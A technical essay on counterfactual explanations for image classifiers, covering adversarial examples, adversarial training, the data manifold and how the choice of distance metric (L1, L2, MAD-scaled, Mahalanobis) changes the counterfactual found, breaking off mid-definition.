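# Counterfactual explanations for image classifiers and the choice of distance metric

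## Counterfactual images, adversarial examples and the data manifold

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is an altered copy of an image, close to the original, that the classifier assigns to a different class chosen in advance. The difference between the two images shows a viewer what would have had to change for the classifier to give the other answer. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed such explanations in 2017 for automated decisions about people. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) repeats their example of a bank customer who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. An image is a grid of pixel values with no entry for something like income, and most small changes to the grid mean nothing to a person.

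*Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken et al., 2024) shows two altered copies of a face that a classifier labels "not blond". The classifier labels both copies "blond" with high confidence. In one, the content of the image has visibly changed, while the other looks the same as the original and differs from it by what appears to be unstructured noise. Slides by Gerken (2023) give the scores for such a perturbation, which raises the probability of "blond" from 0.01 to 0.99.

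A viewer who sees the raised mouth can ask whether a mouth is a sensible basis for the decision and look for the same feature in other photographs. The classifier also responds to the invisible change, but the viewer cannot name that pattern of noise or recognise it elsewhere. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, conclude that such perturbations give the user no real feedback.

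### Scores, losses and gradients

To a computer, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. A classifier is a function that turns this list into one score per class, and a final step usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The function's parameters, often millions of numbers, are learned during training and determine how it scores an image.

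Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The gradient of the loss is a list of how fast the loss would change if each adjustable number increased slightly. Training computes the gradient with respect to the parameters, moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many labelled images.

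Gradient descent, which trains a classifier by adjusting its parameters, can also adjust the pixels of an image while the parameters stay fixed. The loss is then measured against the target class, the one the altered image should receive. Each step changes the pixels to reduce this loss, and the steps continue until the classifier gives the image the target label. Many methods for making counterfactuals build on this procedure.

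### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

On an ordinary classifier the plain loop produces the invisible kind of change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered this and named the results adversarial examples. For an image $x$ and a target label $l$ they looked for the smallest change $r$ that works:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

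Here $f$ is the classifier, $\|r\|_2$ is the straight-line length of the change, and the last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values in their valid range. The formula defines the closest image with another label. A counterfactual explanation is also meant to be this image, and researchers still dispute how adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations differ.

Random noise lowers a classifier's accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a simple classifier's accuracy to zero with adversarial changes whose standard deviation was 0.06 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

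*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traced the effect to the way many small changes add up. Suppose a unit multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and sums the results. Shifting every input by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, increases the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is now the average size of a weight. With 150,528 inputs and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the increase is about a thousand times the average weight, although no single input has changed visibly. Deep networks behave linearly enough for the same method to work, with the signs of the gradient in place of the signs of the weights. One such step, no larger than the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record, changed the label that the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

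The standard defence is adversarial training: show the network perturbed images while it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner problem is to find the change $\delta$, within a permitted set $\mathcal{S}$, that maximizes the loss $L$ on a training image $x$ with correct label $y$. Commonly, $\mathcal{S}$ lets each pixel value change by at most a small fixed amount. The outer problem is to find the parameters $\theta$ that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data $\mathcal{D}$. In practice, training alternates between the two. It takes a few gradient steps on $\delta$ to increase the loss, projecting $\delta$ back into $\mathcal{S}$ after each one,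 and then takes a gradient step on $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the altered image with its original label.

The result is a robust model, one whose output changes little under small perturbations. Robustness is a matter of degree. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined recent models on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The best model labels 79.7% of unperturbed test photographs correctly, and 62.3% under a strong battery of attacks that may shift each pixel value by up to 4/255. Robust models also tend to be less accurate on unperturbed images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones and found that, on ImageNet, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same architecture.

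Robust models are relevant to counterfactuals because attacks on them tend to produce changes of content that a person can see, as Jeanneret and colleagues note. This is of limited help when the deployed classifier is not robust, since retraining it would produce a different model with different reasons for its answers. However, a separate robust model can be used to measure how far apart two images are.

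Such an instrument may match human vision less closely than its name suggests. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed sharply, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the images made for its own pair, each classifier predicted individual people's choices about as well as chance, between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority view of other participants predicted the same choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The images were optimised to provoke disagreement, so the near-chance results describe a hard case rather than everyday photographs. But 17 other robust models, which were not used to make the images, agreed with participants only 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

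### The data manifold and the networks that model it

A pixel grid filled with random numbers looks like static. Photographs of faces make up a tiny fraction of all possible grids, and they vary in a limited number of continuous ways, such as the turn of the head or the direction of the light. Researchers picture the set of these photographs as a thin, curved surface in the space of all pixel grids and call it the data manifold.

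The manifold picture explains much of the noise. A classifier is trained only on images near the manifold, so the training data don't determine how its scores should behave elsewhere. Far more directions lead off the manifold than along it, so Dombrowski and colleagues argue that the gradient is, with high probability, nearly perpendicular to the manifold. The picture also distinguishes closeness in pixel space from closeness along the manifold. Rotating a handwritten digit by a few degrees changes a great many pixels but moves the image only a short distance along the manifold.

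A neural network can approximate the manifold of faces, which has no known formula. A generator turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into an image, and the space of all such codes is its latent space. BigGAN, the generator that Reznik and colleagues used, takes 128 numbers and a choice of class and returns a colour image made of 49,152 values. An encoder finds a code from which the generator can at least approximately reproduce a given photograph. With both networks, one can encode an image, adjust the code step by step until the classifier's answer changes, and turn the result back into an image.

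Dombrowski and colleagues tested the difference on a toy problem with an exactly known manifold, a spiral curve in three-dimensional space whose upper and lower halves formed the two classes. Over 1,000 successful runs, the median final distance from the curve was 2.34 when stepping directly in the input space and 0.01 when stepping in the latent space. The difference is less clear for photographs, because the generator only approximates their manifold and a realistic-looking image can still be an adversarial example.

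Four kinds of generative model supply the generators in this field.

- A variational autoencoder trains an encoder and a generator together, so that encoding an image and decoding the code gives back nearly the same image. The encoder outputs a small cloud of codes instead of a single point, and a penalty keeps the clouds close to a standard bell curve, which makes neighbouring codes decode to similar images.
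- A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains its generator against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. It comes without an encoder, so anyone who wants to edit a real photograph has to train one afterwards or search for a matching code.
- A normalizing flow consists entirely of reversible steps, so each image has exactly one code and the encoder is simply the generator run backwards. The code must then contain as many numbers as the image, which takes a great deal of memory for large pictures.
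- A diffusion model learns to undo noise that its training procedure adds to images in many small steps, and can then turn pure noise into a new picture. Adding a little noise to an existing image and removing it again keeps the layout while wiping out fine adversarial patterns.

### What a changed image adds to a heat map

The more familiar way to explain an image classifier is a saliency map, a heat map over the original picture that marks the pixels with the most influence on the score. *FiRe* (2026) contrasts this with a counterfactual, which shows what visual evidence would need to change.

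Dombrowski and colleagues describe a case in which a heat map fails to expose a classifier's mistake. If every circle in a dataset is twice as large as every square, a classifier may sort by size and ignore shape. A heat map can only highlight the object, which looks correct, but counterfactuals would reveal the mistake by showing bigger squares and smaller circles. Heat maps also fail when the relevant feature is absent from the image. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes a face that a classifier labels "young" even after a generator has aged it; adding either glasses or grey hair to the aged face changes the label to "old". A heat map of the original could not mark glasses that the person is not wearing. For the same reason, *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses counterfactuals for scans that a classifier has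 marked tumour-free, where masking parts of the image to locate a tumour reveals little.

People want these images mainly to catch shortcuts, which are cues that correlate with the label in the training data but aren't part of what the label means. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that many counterfactuals for a smile classifier raised the cheekbones and reddened the cheeks. They then photographed a person with high cheekbones who was not smiling, and the classifier classified the photograph as "smiling". Red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence. This evidence is convincing because the photograph confirms the cue without using a generator.

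Once a shortcut is found, counterfactuals can help remove it. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) created a shortcut by adding a copyright tag to face photographs so that it coincided with smiling. A simulated user who knew the correct answers inspected the counterfactuals and proposed corrections to the training data. After retraining, one of their classifiers made 69.6% fewer errors when the counterfactuals came from their own method, and 3.0% fewer with the weakest of the three rival methods. A human inspector would not have the correct answers and might achieve less.

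The third use is in medicine. Dombrowski and colleagues altered healthy chest X-rays until a classifier labeled them as showing an enlarged heart. A radiologist can then check whether the heart has grown in the altered scan or something irrelevant has changed. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) argues that such images inherit the classifier's shortcuts, and instead builds counterfactuals from sets of healthy and diseased scans without a classifier. This method suits studies of the disease, but someone auditing the classifier needs images that show its shortcuts.

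### Datasets and two recurring numbers

Most experiments draw on a handful of image collections.

| Dataset | Images | Usual question for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Faces, each with labels for 40 attributes | Smiling or not, blond or not, young or old |
| FFHQ | 70,000 faces without labels | The same, using classifiers trained on CelebA |
| AFHQ | Cats, dogs and wild animals | Which kind of animal |
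| PlantVillage | Leaves of several plant species | Healthy or diseased |
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 categories | Which category, often within a similar pair such as cheetah and cougar |
| Camelyon17 | Microscope images of tissue from several hospitals | Benign or malignant |

The flip rate is the share of attempted counterfactuals that the classifier assigns to the target class, so 95% means that one attempt in twenty failed. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) uses features computed by a neural network to compare the counterfactuals with a set of real images. A lower FID means that the feature statistics of the two sets are more similar.

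## How the distance term decides the answer

The two aims of a counterfactual, a new label and closeness to the original, pull against each other. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, put both aims into one formula. For an input $x$, a scoring function $f$ and a desired score $y'$, they look for the altered input $x'$ that solves

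$$\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; d(x,x')+\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 .$$

The first term is the distance between the two inputs. The second is a classification loss, which is zero when $x'$ has exactly the desired score. For an image classifier, the cross-entropy loss for the target class can replace this loss.

$\lambda$ controls how heavily the objective penalizes missing the target. If it is small, the distance term outweighs this penalty, and the search returns a nearly unchanged input with its old label. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve for $x'$, increase $\lambda$ and solve again, until the score is close enough to $y'$. Because the objective for a neural network can have many local minima, they run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other minima can serve as alternative explanations.

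Increasing $\lambda$ without limit leads to the constrained problem of minimising $d(x,x')$ subject to $f(x')=y'$. Browne and Swift write the problem in this form, which is that of Szegedy and colleagues with a general distance in place of the straight-line length. It has the same ideal solution as Wachter's form, but the two are not equally easy to compute. Russell (2019) warns in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* that a very large $\lambda$ makes the search unstable, because the objective then forms a deep, narrow valley around the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. Russell keeps the constraint explicit and uses a linear or integer programming solver, but this requires a linear classifier.

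For a linear score $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$ and the squared straight-line distance, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, solved the objective exactly. They attach $\lambda$ to the distance instead of the loss, so raising it has the opposite effect, and code from different groups may differ in the same way. In Wachter's notation, their solution moves $x$ along $w$ and closes a fraction

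$$\frac{\lambda\|w\|^2}{1+\lambda\|w\|^2}$$

of the gap between the current score and the desired one. The fraction is one half when $\lambda\|w\|^2$ is 1, and 99% when it is 99. In this case $\lambda$ decides how far the input moves and has no influence on the direction. No finite value closes the gap completely, so a search that aims exactly at the boundary stops just short of it.

### Wachter's distance and the tests on tabular data

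Wachter and colleagues suggest the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes, with each feature divided by its median absolute deviation (MAD):

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},\qquad \mathrm{MAD}_k=\operatorname{median}_j\Big|X_{j,k}-\operatorname{median}_l\,X_{l,k}\Big| .$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) of a feature is the median distance of its values from their median over the dataset. For a normal distribution, it is about two thirds of the standard deviation. Dividing each feature's change by its MAD penalizes changes less in features that vary a lot and more in features that hardly vary. A few extreme values can inflate the standard deviation but barely affect the MAD. The L1 norm tends to give sparse answers, which change only a few features and are therefore easier for a person to read.

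The main test used a table of data on law students. A small neural network with 941 weights predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam (LSAT) score. The aim was to find what would have to change for a student's predicted grade to be exactly average. For one student with an above-average prediction, a GPA of 3.7 and an LSAT score of 48.0, each of three distance metrics gave a different answer.

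| Distance | New GPA | New LSAT score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared L2, rescaled by standard deviation | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| L1 divided by MAD | 3.7 | 32.4 |

A negative GPA is impossible. Plain L2 produces one because it counts a point of GPA the same as a point of LSAT, although GPA has a much smaller range. Rescaling removes the problem, and the L1 version also leaves the GPA alone. (The printed formula for the rescaled L2 distance divides each squared difference by the standard deviation and not by its square, so some dependence on units remains.)

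The table records race as 0 or 1, but the unrestricted search returned values such as 0.9 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues then fixed race at 0 and at 1 in separate runs and kept the closer result. For both Black students among their five examples, the counterfactuals under all three distances changed race to white, which shows that the network's predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues add that a variable that stays the same in a counterfactual may still matter to the classifier. The unchanged GPA of 3.7 is therefore no evidence that the network ignores GPA.

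In a second test, a model predicted the risk of diabetes from eight medical measurements. With the MAD-weighted distance, typical counterfactuals changed one or two of them, such as insulin level alone. In both tests, people already know what each column means. Wachter and colleagues did not test images, and wrote that researchers need to characterise such data better before counterfactuals can reliably explain decisions about them.

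No single distance has become standard. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists more than half a dozen in use and notes that the choice significantly affects the results. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, measures closeness by Euclidean (L2) distance when features are continuous. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), which examines counterfactuals that language models give for their own decisions, includes the MAD-weighted L1 distance among several.

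### The smallest change for a linear classifier

The effect of the distance can be worked out exactly for a linear score $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$. Suppose we measure a change $\delta$ by the quadratic expression $\delta^\top G\,\delta$, where the matrix $G$ determines how heavily a change in each direction counts. When $G$ is the identity matrix, this is the squared L2 distance. For small changes, the squares of many smooth distances also take roughly this form, with a $G$ that depends on the starting image.

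To reach the decision boundary, the change must cancel the current score, so $w\cdot\delta=-f(x)$. At the cheapest such change, the gradient of the cost, $2G\delta$, has to be a multiple of $w$. Otherwise one could slide along the boundary and pay less. It follows that $\delta$ is a multiple of $G^{-1}w$, and the boundary condition fixes the multiple:

$$\delta=-\,f(x)\;\frac{G^{-1}w}{w^\top G^{-1}w}.$$

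The direction of the change depends on both the classifier, through $w$, and the metric, through $G^{-1}$. When $G$ is the identity matrix, the direction is $w$, and the formula gives the step that DeepFool, an adversarial attack, repeats until the label changes.

Another common choice for $G$ is the inverse of the data's covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. This gives the Mahalanobis distance. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) explains that, for tabular data, this distance is meant to keep counterfactuals near the training data and consistent with its correlations. Since $G^{-1}$ is now $\Sigma$, the change points along $\Sigma w$. Each entry of $\Sigma w$ is the covariance between one feature and the score across the dataset, so features that vary more strongly with the score change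 more.

Under the L1 norm, changing a feature raises the score by a certain amount per unit of distance. The smallest change that reaches the target score therefore alters only the feature with the highest gain.

### One classifier and four distances

Suppose a classifier has two inputs. The content feature $s$ might be how far the corners of a mouth are raised, and it has a standard deviation of 1 across the data. The nuisance feature $n$, perhaps the strength of a faint pixel pattern, has a standard deviation of only 0.01 and varies independently of $s$. The score is

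$$f(s,n)=s+10n-1,$$

and the label changes where the score crosses zero. The starting point is $(0,0)$, where the score is −1, so the change has to add 1.

With L2, the change is the weights $(1,10)$ divided by their squared length, $1+100=101$, which gives $(1/101,\,10/101)$, or about $(0.0099,\,0.099)$. With plain L1, the change is $(0,\,0.1)$, all of it on $n$, because a unit of $n$ adds 10 to the score and a unit of $s$ adds only 1.

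For the Mahalanobis distance, $\Sigma$ has the variances 1 and 0.0001 on its diagonal. Then $\Sigma w=(1,\,0.001)$ and $w^\top\Sigma w=1.01$, so the answer is about $(0.990,\,0.001)$. With L1 divided by the standard deviation, the answer is $(1,\,0)$, because increasing $s$ by one standard deviation adds 1 to the score, while increasing $n$ by one standard deviation adds only 0.1. Dividing by the MAD gives the same result if both features are normally distributed.

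| Distance | Change in $s$ | Change in $n$ | Standard deviations along $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 9.9 |
| L1 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.990 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| L1 divided by deviation | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All four answers lie exactly on the same classifier's boundary, but the L2 and Mahalanobis changes differ in direction by 84 degrees. In the L2 answer, the mouth has hardly moved and a pattern appears ten times stronger than its usual variation, while the Mahalanobis answer shows a raised mouth. Sparsity alone doesn't help, because the plain L1 answer is perfectly sparse and lies even further from the data than the L2 answer.

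The weight of 10 on $n$ has almost no effect on ordinary data. The term $10n$ has a standard deviation of 0.1 and supplies about 1% of the variance of the score. If both features follow a bell curve, deleting the term would change the label of about 2% of the data. Training for accuracy therefore does little to remove such a weight. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) demonstrates this with a linear classifier that separates real images of handwritten threes from sevens. As weight was added along a direction in which the digits hardly vary, the classifier's performance on normal digits stayed the same, but smaller and smaller changes along that direction were enough to flip the label.

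The answers also depend on how much the nuisance $n$ varies in the data. If its standard deviation were above 0.1, the counterfactual under the scaled L1 distance would change only $n$. This is useful in an audit, because a shortcut that varies a good deal, such as a copyright tag on many photographs, can show up in the counterfactual when changing it adds little to these distances.

### When the data's covariance removes too much

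A counterfactual found with the Mahalanobis distance can also leave out a feature the classifier relies on. A brain-imaging study, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, gives an example with two measurements. One equals the quantity of interest minus some noise, and the other equals the noise. Their sum equals the quantity, so both get a weight of 1, although the second is unrelated to the quantity. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

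Suppose the quantity and the noise are independent, each has variance 1, and the score has to rise by 1. L2 splits the change evenly, $(0.5,\,0.5)$. The Mahalanobis change is $(1,\,0)$, because the second measurement has no covariance with the score. Dividing each squared change by that measurement's variance gives $(0.67,\,0.33)$ instead, because only the full covariance matrix includes the link between the noise in the two measurements.

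*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) proves that in a similar two-feature problem, the closest Euclidean counterfactual always changes the suppressor if the noise in the two features is correlated. A reader may wrongly conclude that the suppressor is related to the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that manipulating the suppressor can have no effect on the real outcome.

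Whether this counts against L2 depends on what the reader wants to know. A suppressor is a poor answer for a patient who asks what to change about their health. An engineer auditing the classifier may want to see the suppressor, because the classifier uses it and raising the second measurement alone would also flip the label. The Mahalanobis counterfactual does not show this.

### Why scaling each pixel does not help

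In the table of law students, dividing by each column's deviation largely determined which counterfactuals were found. Pixels in ordinary photographs share one brightness scale and vary by broadly similar amounts, so dividing them all by nearly the same number barely changes the relative distances between images.

The directions in which images hardly vary are combinations of pixels. Neighbouring pixels usually brighten and darken together, and large differences between them are rare. The two-feature example can be rewritten in this form. Let $p$ and $q$ be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, measured from their averages, with $s=(p+q)/\sqrt2$ and $n=(p-q)/\sqrt2$. Both pixels now have a standard deviation of 0.71, and their correlation is 0.9998. The classifier is the same as before, but its score reads

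$$f=7.78\,p-6.36\,q-1 .$$

Because both pixels have the same deviation, scaled L2 gives the same answer as plain L2, about $(0.077,\,-0.063)$. One pixel becomes brighter and the other darker, which is the same change as before, 9.9 deviations along $n$. Scaled L1 changes only $p$, by 0.129, and the result is 9.1 deviations out. The Mahalanobis distance still gives the sensible answer, with both pixels brighter by 0.70, because $\Sigma$ includes their correlation.

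The MAD also causes a problem for images. If a pixel has the same value in more than half of them, its MAD is zero and the distance formula divides by zero. For example, the outer pixels of the MNIST digits are always black. Russell had the same problem with yes-or-no features in tabular data and used a rescaled standard deviation for those features instead.

Sparsity is also less meaningful when the features are pixels. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* distinguishes which pixels change from how much they change, and argues that a sensible distance should account for at least one of these. A small set of changed pixels can identify a specific part of a scan. But making a smile larger alters thousands of pixels slightly, and Browne and Swift cite attacks that flip a label by changing a single pixel.

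The obvious remedy is to use the full covariance matrix, but for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels it has 22.7 billion entries and takes up about 90 gigabytes in single precision. It can be inverted only if it is estimated from more images than there are pixel values, here over 150,000, or if a regularizing term is added. It also captures only linear relations between pixels, whereas the data manifold is curved.

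*Enhancing Counterfactual Image Generation Using Mahalanobis Distance with Distribution Preferences* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies a Mahalanobis-type distance to the features inside the classifier, which are far fewer than the pixels. It then searches for a generated image whose features match the result. The experiments cover only MNIST, so they don't show how the method would work on photographs. The printed formula has $\Sigma$ where a Mahalanobis distance needs the inverse covariance. Using the covariance itself would penalize the most common variations most heavily, so the matrix is worth checking before implementing the method.

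### Many pixels, each changed a little

The number of inputs makes the L2 answer harder to see. Take a linear classifier on the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, each between 0 and 1. Let every weight have size 0.01, with either sign, and let the score be 10 away from the boundary. The squared length of $w$ is $150{,}528\times0.0001\approx15.05$, so the smallest L2 change moves each value by

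$$\frac{10\times0.01}{15.05}\approx0.0066 ,$$

or 1.7 grey levels out of 255. This is the sum from Goodfellow and colleagues run backwards: it starts from the required change in the score and finds the shift per pixel. With the same weights and margin, an MNIST digit of 784 pixels would need a shift of 1.28 per pixel, more than the whole range from black to white. A classifier trained on such small images would probably have larger weights, so the comparison isolates the effect of dimension and does not predict how real networks compare.

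Plain L1 does not rule this change out. When all weights have the same size, every way of dividing the required change among the pixels gives the same L1 distance of 1,000, including the even spread that L2 selects. When the weights differ, L1 concentrates the change on the pixels with the largest ones. Even then, if no weight is above 0.01, at least a thousand values would have to change, because no value can move by more than 1.

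The calculation assumes that the margin stays at 10 regardless of the number of pixels. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that linearity alone does not create adversarial examples, because the boundary must also lie close to the data and be tilted relative to it. The numbers above support this. If typical images lay half the brightness range from the boundary in every pixel, always in the direction of the weights, the margin would be about 750 and the smallest change would be plainly visible. A margin of 10 means that the weights mostly respond to patterns that real images barely contain, like the nuisance feature $n$.

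### A distance taken from the data distribution

In *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024) derive a distance from an assumption about the distribution counterfactuals are drawn from. They show that, for a linear model, minimising Wachter's objective with squared L2 distance is equivalent to finding the most probable point under a bell-shaped distribution. The distance term corresponds to drawing the counterfactual from a distribution that is centred on the original and spreads equally in every direction, regardless of what the data look like, so much of it can lie where there are no data.

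Their alternative treats the original and the counterfactual as two related draws from the same data. Both have the data's mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the covariance between them is $\alpha\Sigma$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Once $x$ is known, the standard formula for jointly Gaussian variables gives the distribution of $x'$. It is centred on

$$c=(1-\alpha)\,\mu+\alpha x ,$$

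and its covariance is proportional to $\Sigma$. The squared distance is therefore $(x'-c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x'-c)$. This is a Mahalanobis distance measured from a point on the line between the average of the data and the original. With $\alpha$ near 1, the point is almost the original. With $\alpha$ near 0, it is almost the average, and similarity to the original no longer counts. In the two-feature example the original is already at the average, if both features have mean zero, so the answer is again $(0.990,\,0.001)$ for any $\alpha$.

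Measuring from $c$ can change features that don't affect the label when the original is unusual. Suppose a third feature has no weight in the classifier, is uncorrelated with the others and lies two standard deviations above its mean. At $\alpha=0.3$, the counterfactual moves it to 0.6 standard deviations above its mean. A viewer could mistake this shift for part of the explanation.

Williams and colleagues ran their main comparison on four tabular datasets, producing 3,000 counterfactuals per method. They measured what share of each counterfactual's five nearest real data points had the desired label. Replacing L2 with their distance in Wachter's method raised this share on all four datasets, for example from 18% to 42% on a dataset about rice. It also moved the counterfactuals further from the originals, and on a dataset of home-equity loans it raised the average number of unnecessary changes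 from 1.8 to 6.9. A method that searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder scored higher than the modified Wachter method on all four datasets, but made even larger changes.

They also asked people to choose between explanations, again for tabular data only, and found no method that people consistently preferred. In the comparisons about income, at least 40 of 573 answers cited more detail or information as the reason for the choice, and 8 cited fewer changes. Some respondents rejected a counterfactual because the change seemed too small to justify the new outcome.

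Williams and colleagues tried the distance on MNIST digits, small grey pictures of clothing, and photographs of cats and dogs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They show example pictures but no measured comparison. When they turned a bag into a T-shirt, L2 gave a noisy outline of sleeves, while their distance gave clear sleeves. On the cats and dogs, L2 mostly added noise, while the changes made with their distance followed the contours of the face.

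It is hard to credit the covariance alone for the improvement. Williams and colleagues added a little random noise to every pixel so that they could invert the covariance matrix, which also limits how heavily the distance can penalise patterns that real images lack. On MNIST, $\alpha=0.99$ gave nearly the same digits as L2 and the clearer digits came at $\alpha=0.3$, so much of the gain may come from the pull towards the average image. Williams and colleagues consider a Gaussian over pixels a poor model of images, and suggest placing it over the latent codes of a generator instead.

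## What separates an explanation from an adversarial example

A search for the closest image that the classifier labels differently can return a visible change of content or invisible noise. Browne and Swift call this puzzle the explanatory divide, because the same calculation gives a bank customer a useful answer about income but gives an engineer two photographs that look identical. To decide whether to believe a counterfactual image, people need a criterion that separates the two outcomes. Researchers have tried to base one on the distance, the realism of the image, the meaning of what changes, and the true label.

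### Unsuitable distances and impossible worlds

When Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, they noticed the overlap with adversarial examples. The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change that alters an image's label, and they called its result "a counterfactual by a different name". They also gave two reasons why such images fail as explanations.

One difference is that adversarial attacks use distances unsuited to explanation. These distances favour small changes to many variables, but a person can only take in changes to a few.

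The other reason comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis judges the sentence "if the customer had earned more, the bank would have granted the loan" by considering the possible world most like ours in which the customer did earn more, and asking whether the bank grants the loan there. An image from outside the space of real images does not describe such a world, however close it is to the original. Wachter and colleagues hold that coming from a possible world matters at least as much as being close.

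There is evidence for both reasons. In the two-feature example, replacing L2 with the Mahalanobis distance turned a burst of noise into a raised mouth, with the same classifier. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured how far ordinary adversarial images lie from the manifold. They drew the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them by known amounts, so they knew the manifold exactly. For each adversarial image, they looked for the nearest clean drawing of the same letter in the same typeface. This was almost always the original image, so the attacks had moved the images almost straight off the manifold.

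### One pixel, and a printed photograph

Browne and Swift reject both reasons. They answer the complaint about distances by citing Su and colleagues, who allowed an attack to change only one pixel. They say this was enough, in most cases, to give the image at least one other label. The change is as sparse as possible and a viewer can find it, but learning that one pixel would have to be redder does not explain why a network labeled the image a building.

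This rules out sparsity as the criterion, as the plain L1 answer in the two-feature example already suggested, but it does not rule out every distance. Browne and Swift say that changing the metric does not change the nature of the method, though they consider only simple norms such as L1 and L2.

Browne and Swift dispute the argument that adversarial examples, unlike explanations, don't show possible worlds. They cite Kurakin and colleagues, among others, whose adversarial images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed with a poor camera. Those photographs showed real sheets of paper, so they can hardly be called impossible. Browne and Swift concede that such specific noise would be unlikely to arise by chance, but an attacker can add it deliberately.

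The printed adversarial image refutes Wachter and colleagues only if "possible" means that a camera could take the picture. Their phrase about the space of real images suggests a narrower meaning, that the picture resembles ordinary photographs. A print covered in adversarial noise can exist and still be extremely rare among ordinary photographs. Refuting the narrower claim would require adversarial images without the noise.

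### Whether the changed quantities mean anything

Browne and Swift reject both reasons and propose that an explanation differs from an adversarial example because the features it changes have meaning for people. People understand income, school grades and body-mass index, and can argue about them. If changing an applicant's race reverses a hiring decision, the counterfactual explains the decision, even if it justifies only overturning it. The brightness of a pixel has no comparable meaning, though the same mathematics applies to both kinds of number.

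For images, they would therefore like counterfactuals about units inside the network. In their invented example, a picture was labelled "building" because a unit that responds to hubcaps had an activation of 0.32. If the activation had been 0.87, the label would have been "car". But many units have no clear meaning. Researchers have found one that responds to cats and foxes but also to cars.

This demand is stricter than necessary. It is enough for the difference between the two images to be meaningful, even if the individual numbers are not. In the visibly altered face, no single pixel means anything, yet a viewer can name what changed. Freiesleben (2020) makes a similar point in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, citing methods that appear to produce meaningful counterfactual images without naming any hidden units.

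Changing a feature that people understand can still deceive a model. Freiesleben describes a loan applicant who gets the money by claiming two more pets than she has. Everyone understands what the number of pets means, but the false entry still tricks the system. It also reveals that the bank's model uses the number of pets in its decision, so the same altered form can serve as both an attack and an explanation.

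### The true label and the tolerance on distance

Freiesleben argues that the difference lies in the true label, and supports this with a thought experiment about a classifier that is right about every image that has a correct answer. Starting from a handwritten 3, one can still search for the closest image that the classifier labels 9, and that image will really show a 9. Counterfactuals therefore exist for this classifier, but adversarial examples do not, because nobody can fool it. The two concepts must then be different, even if the same formula finds both.

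His definitions follow from this. Let $f(x)$ be the label of the original $x$, and $d$ the distance.

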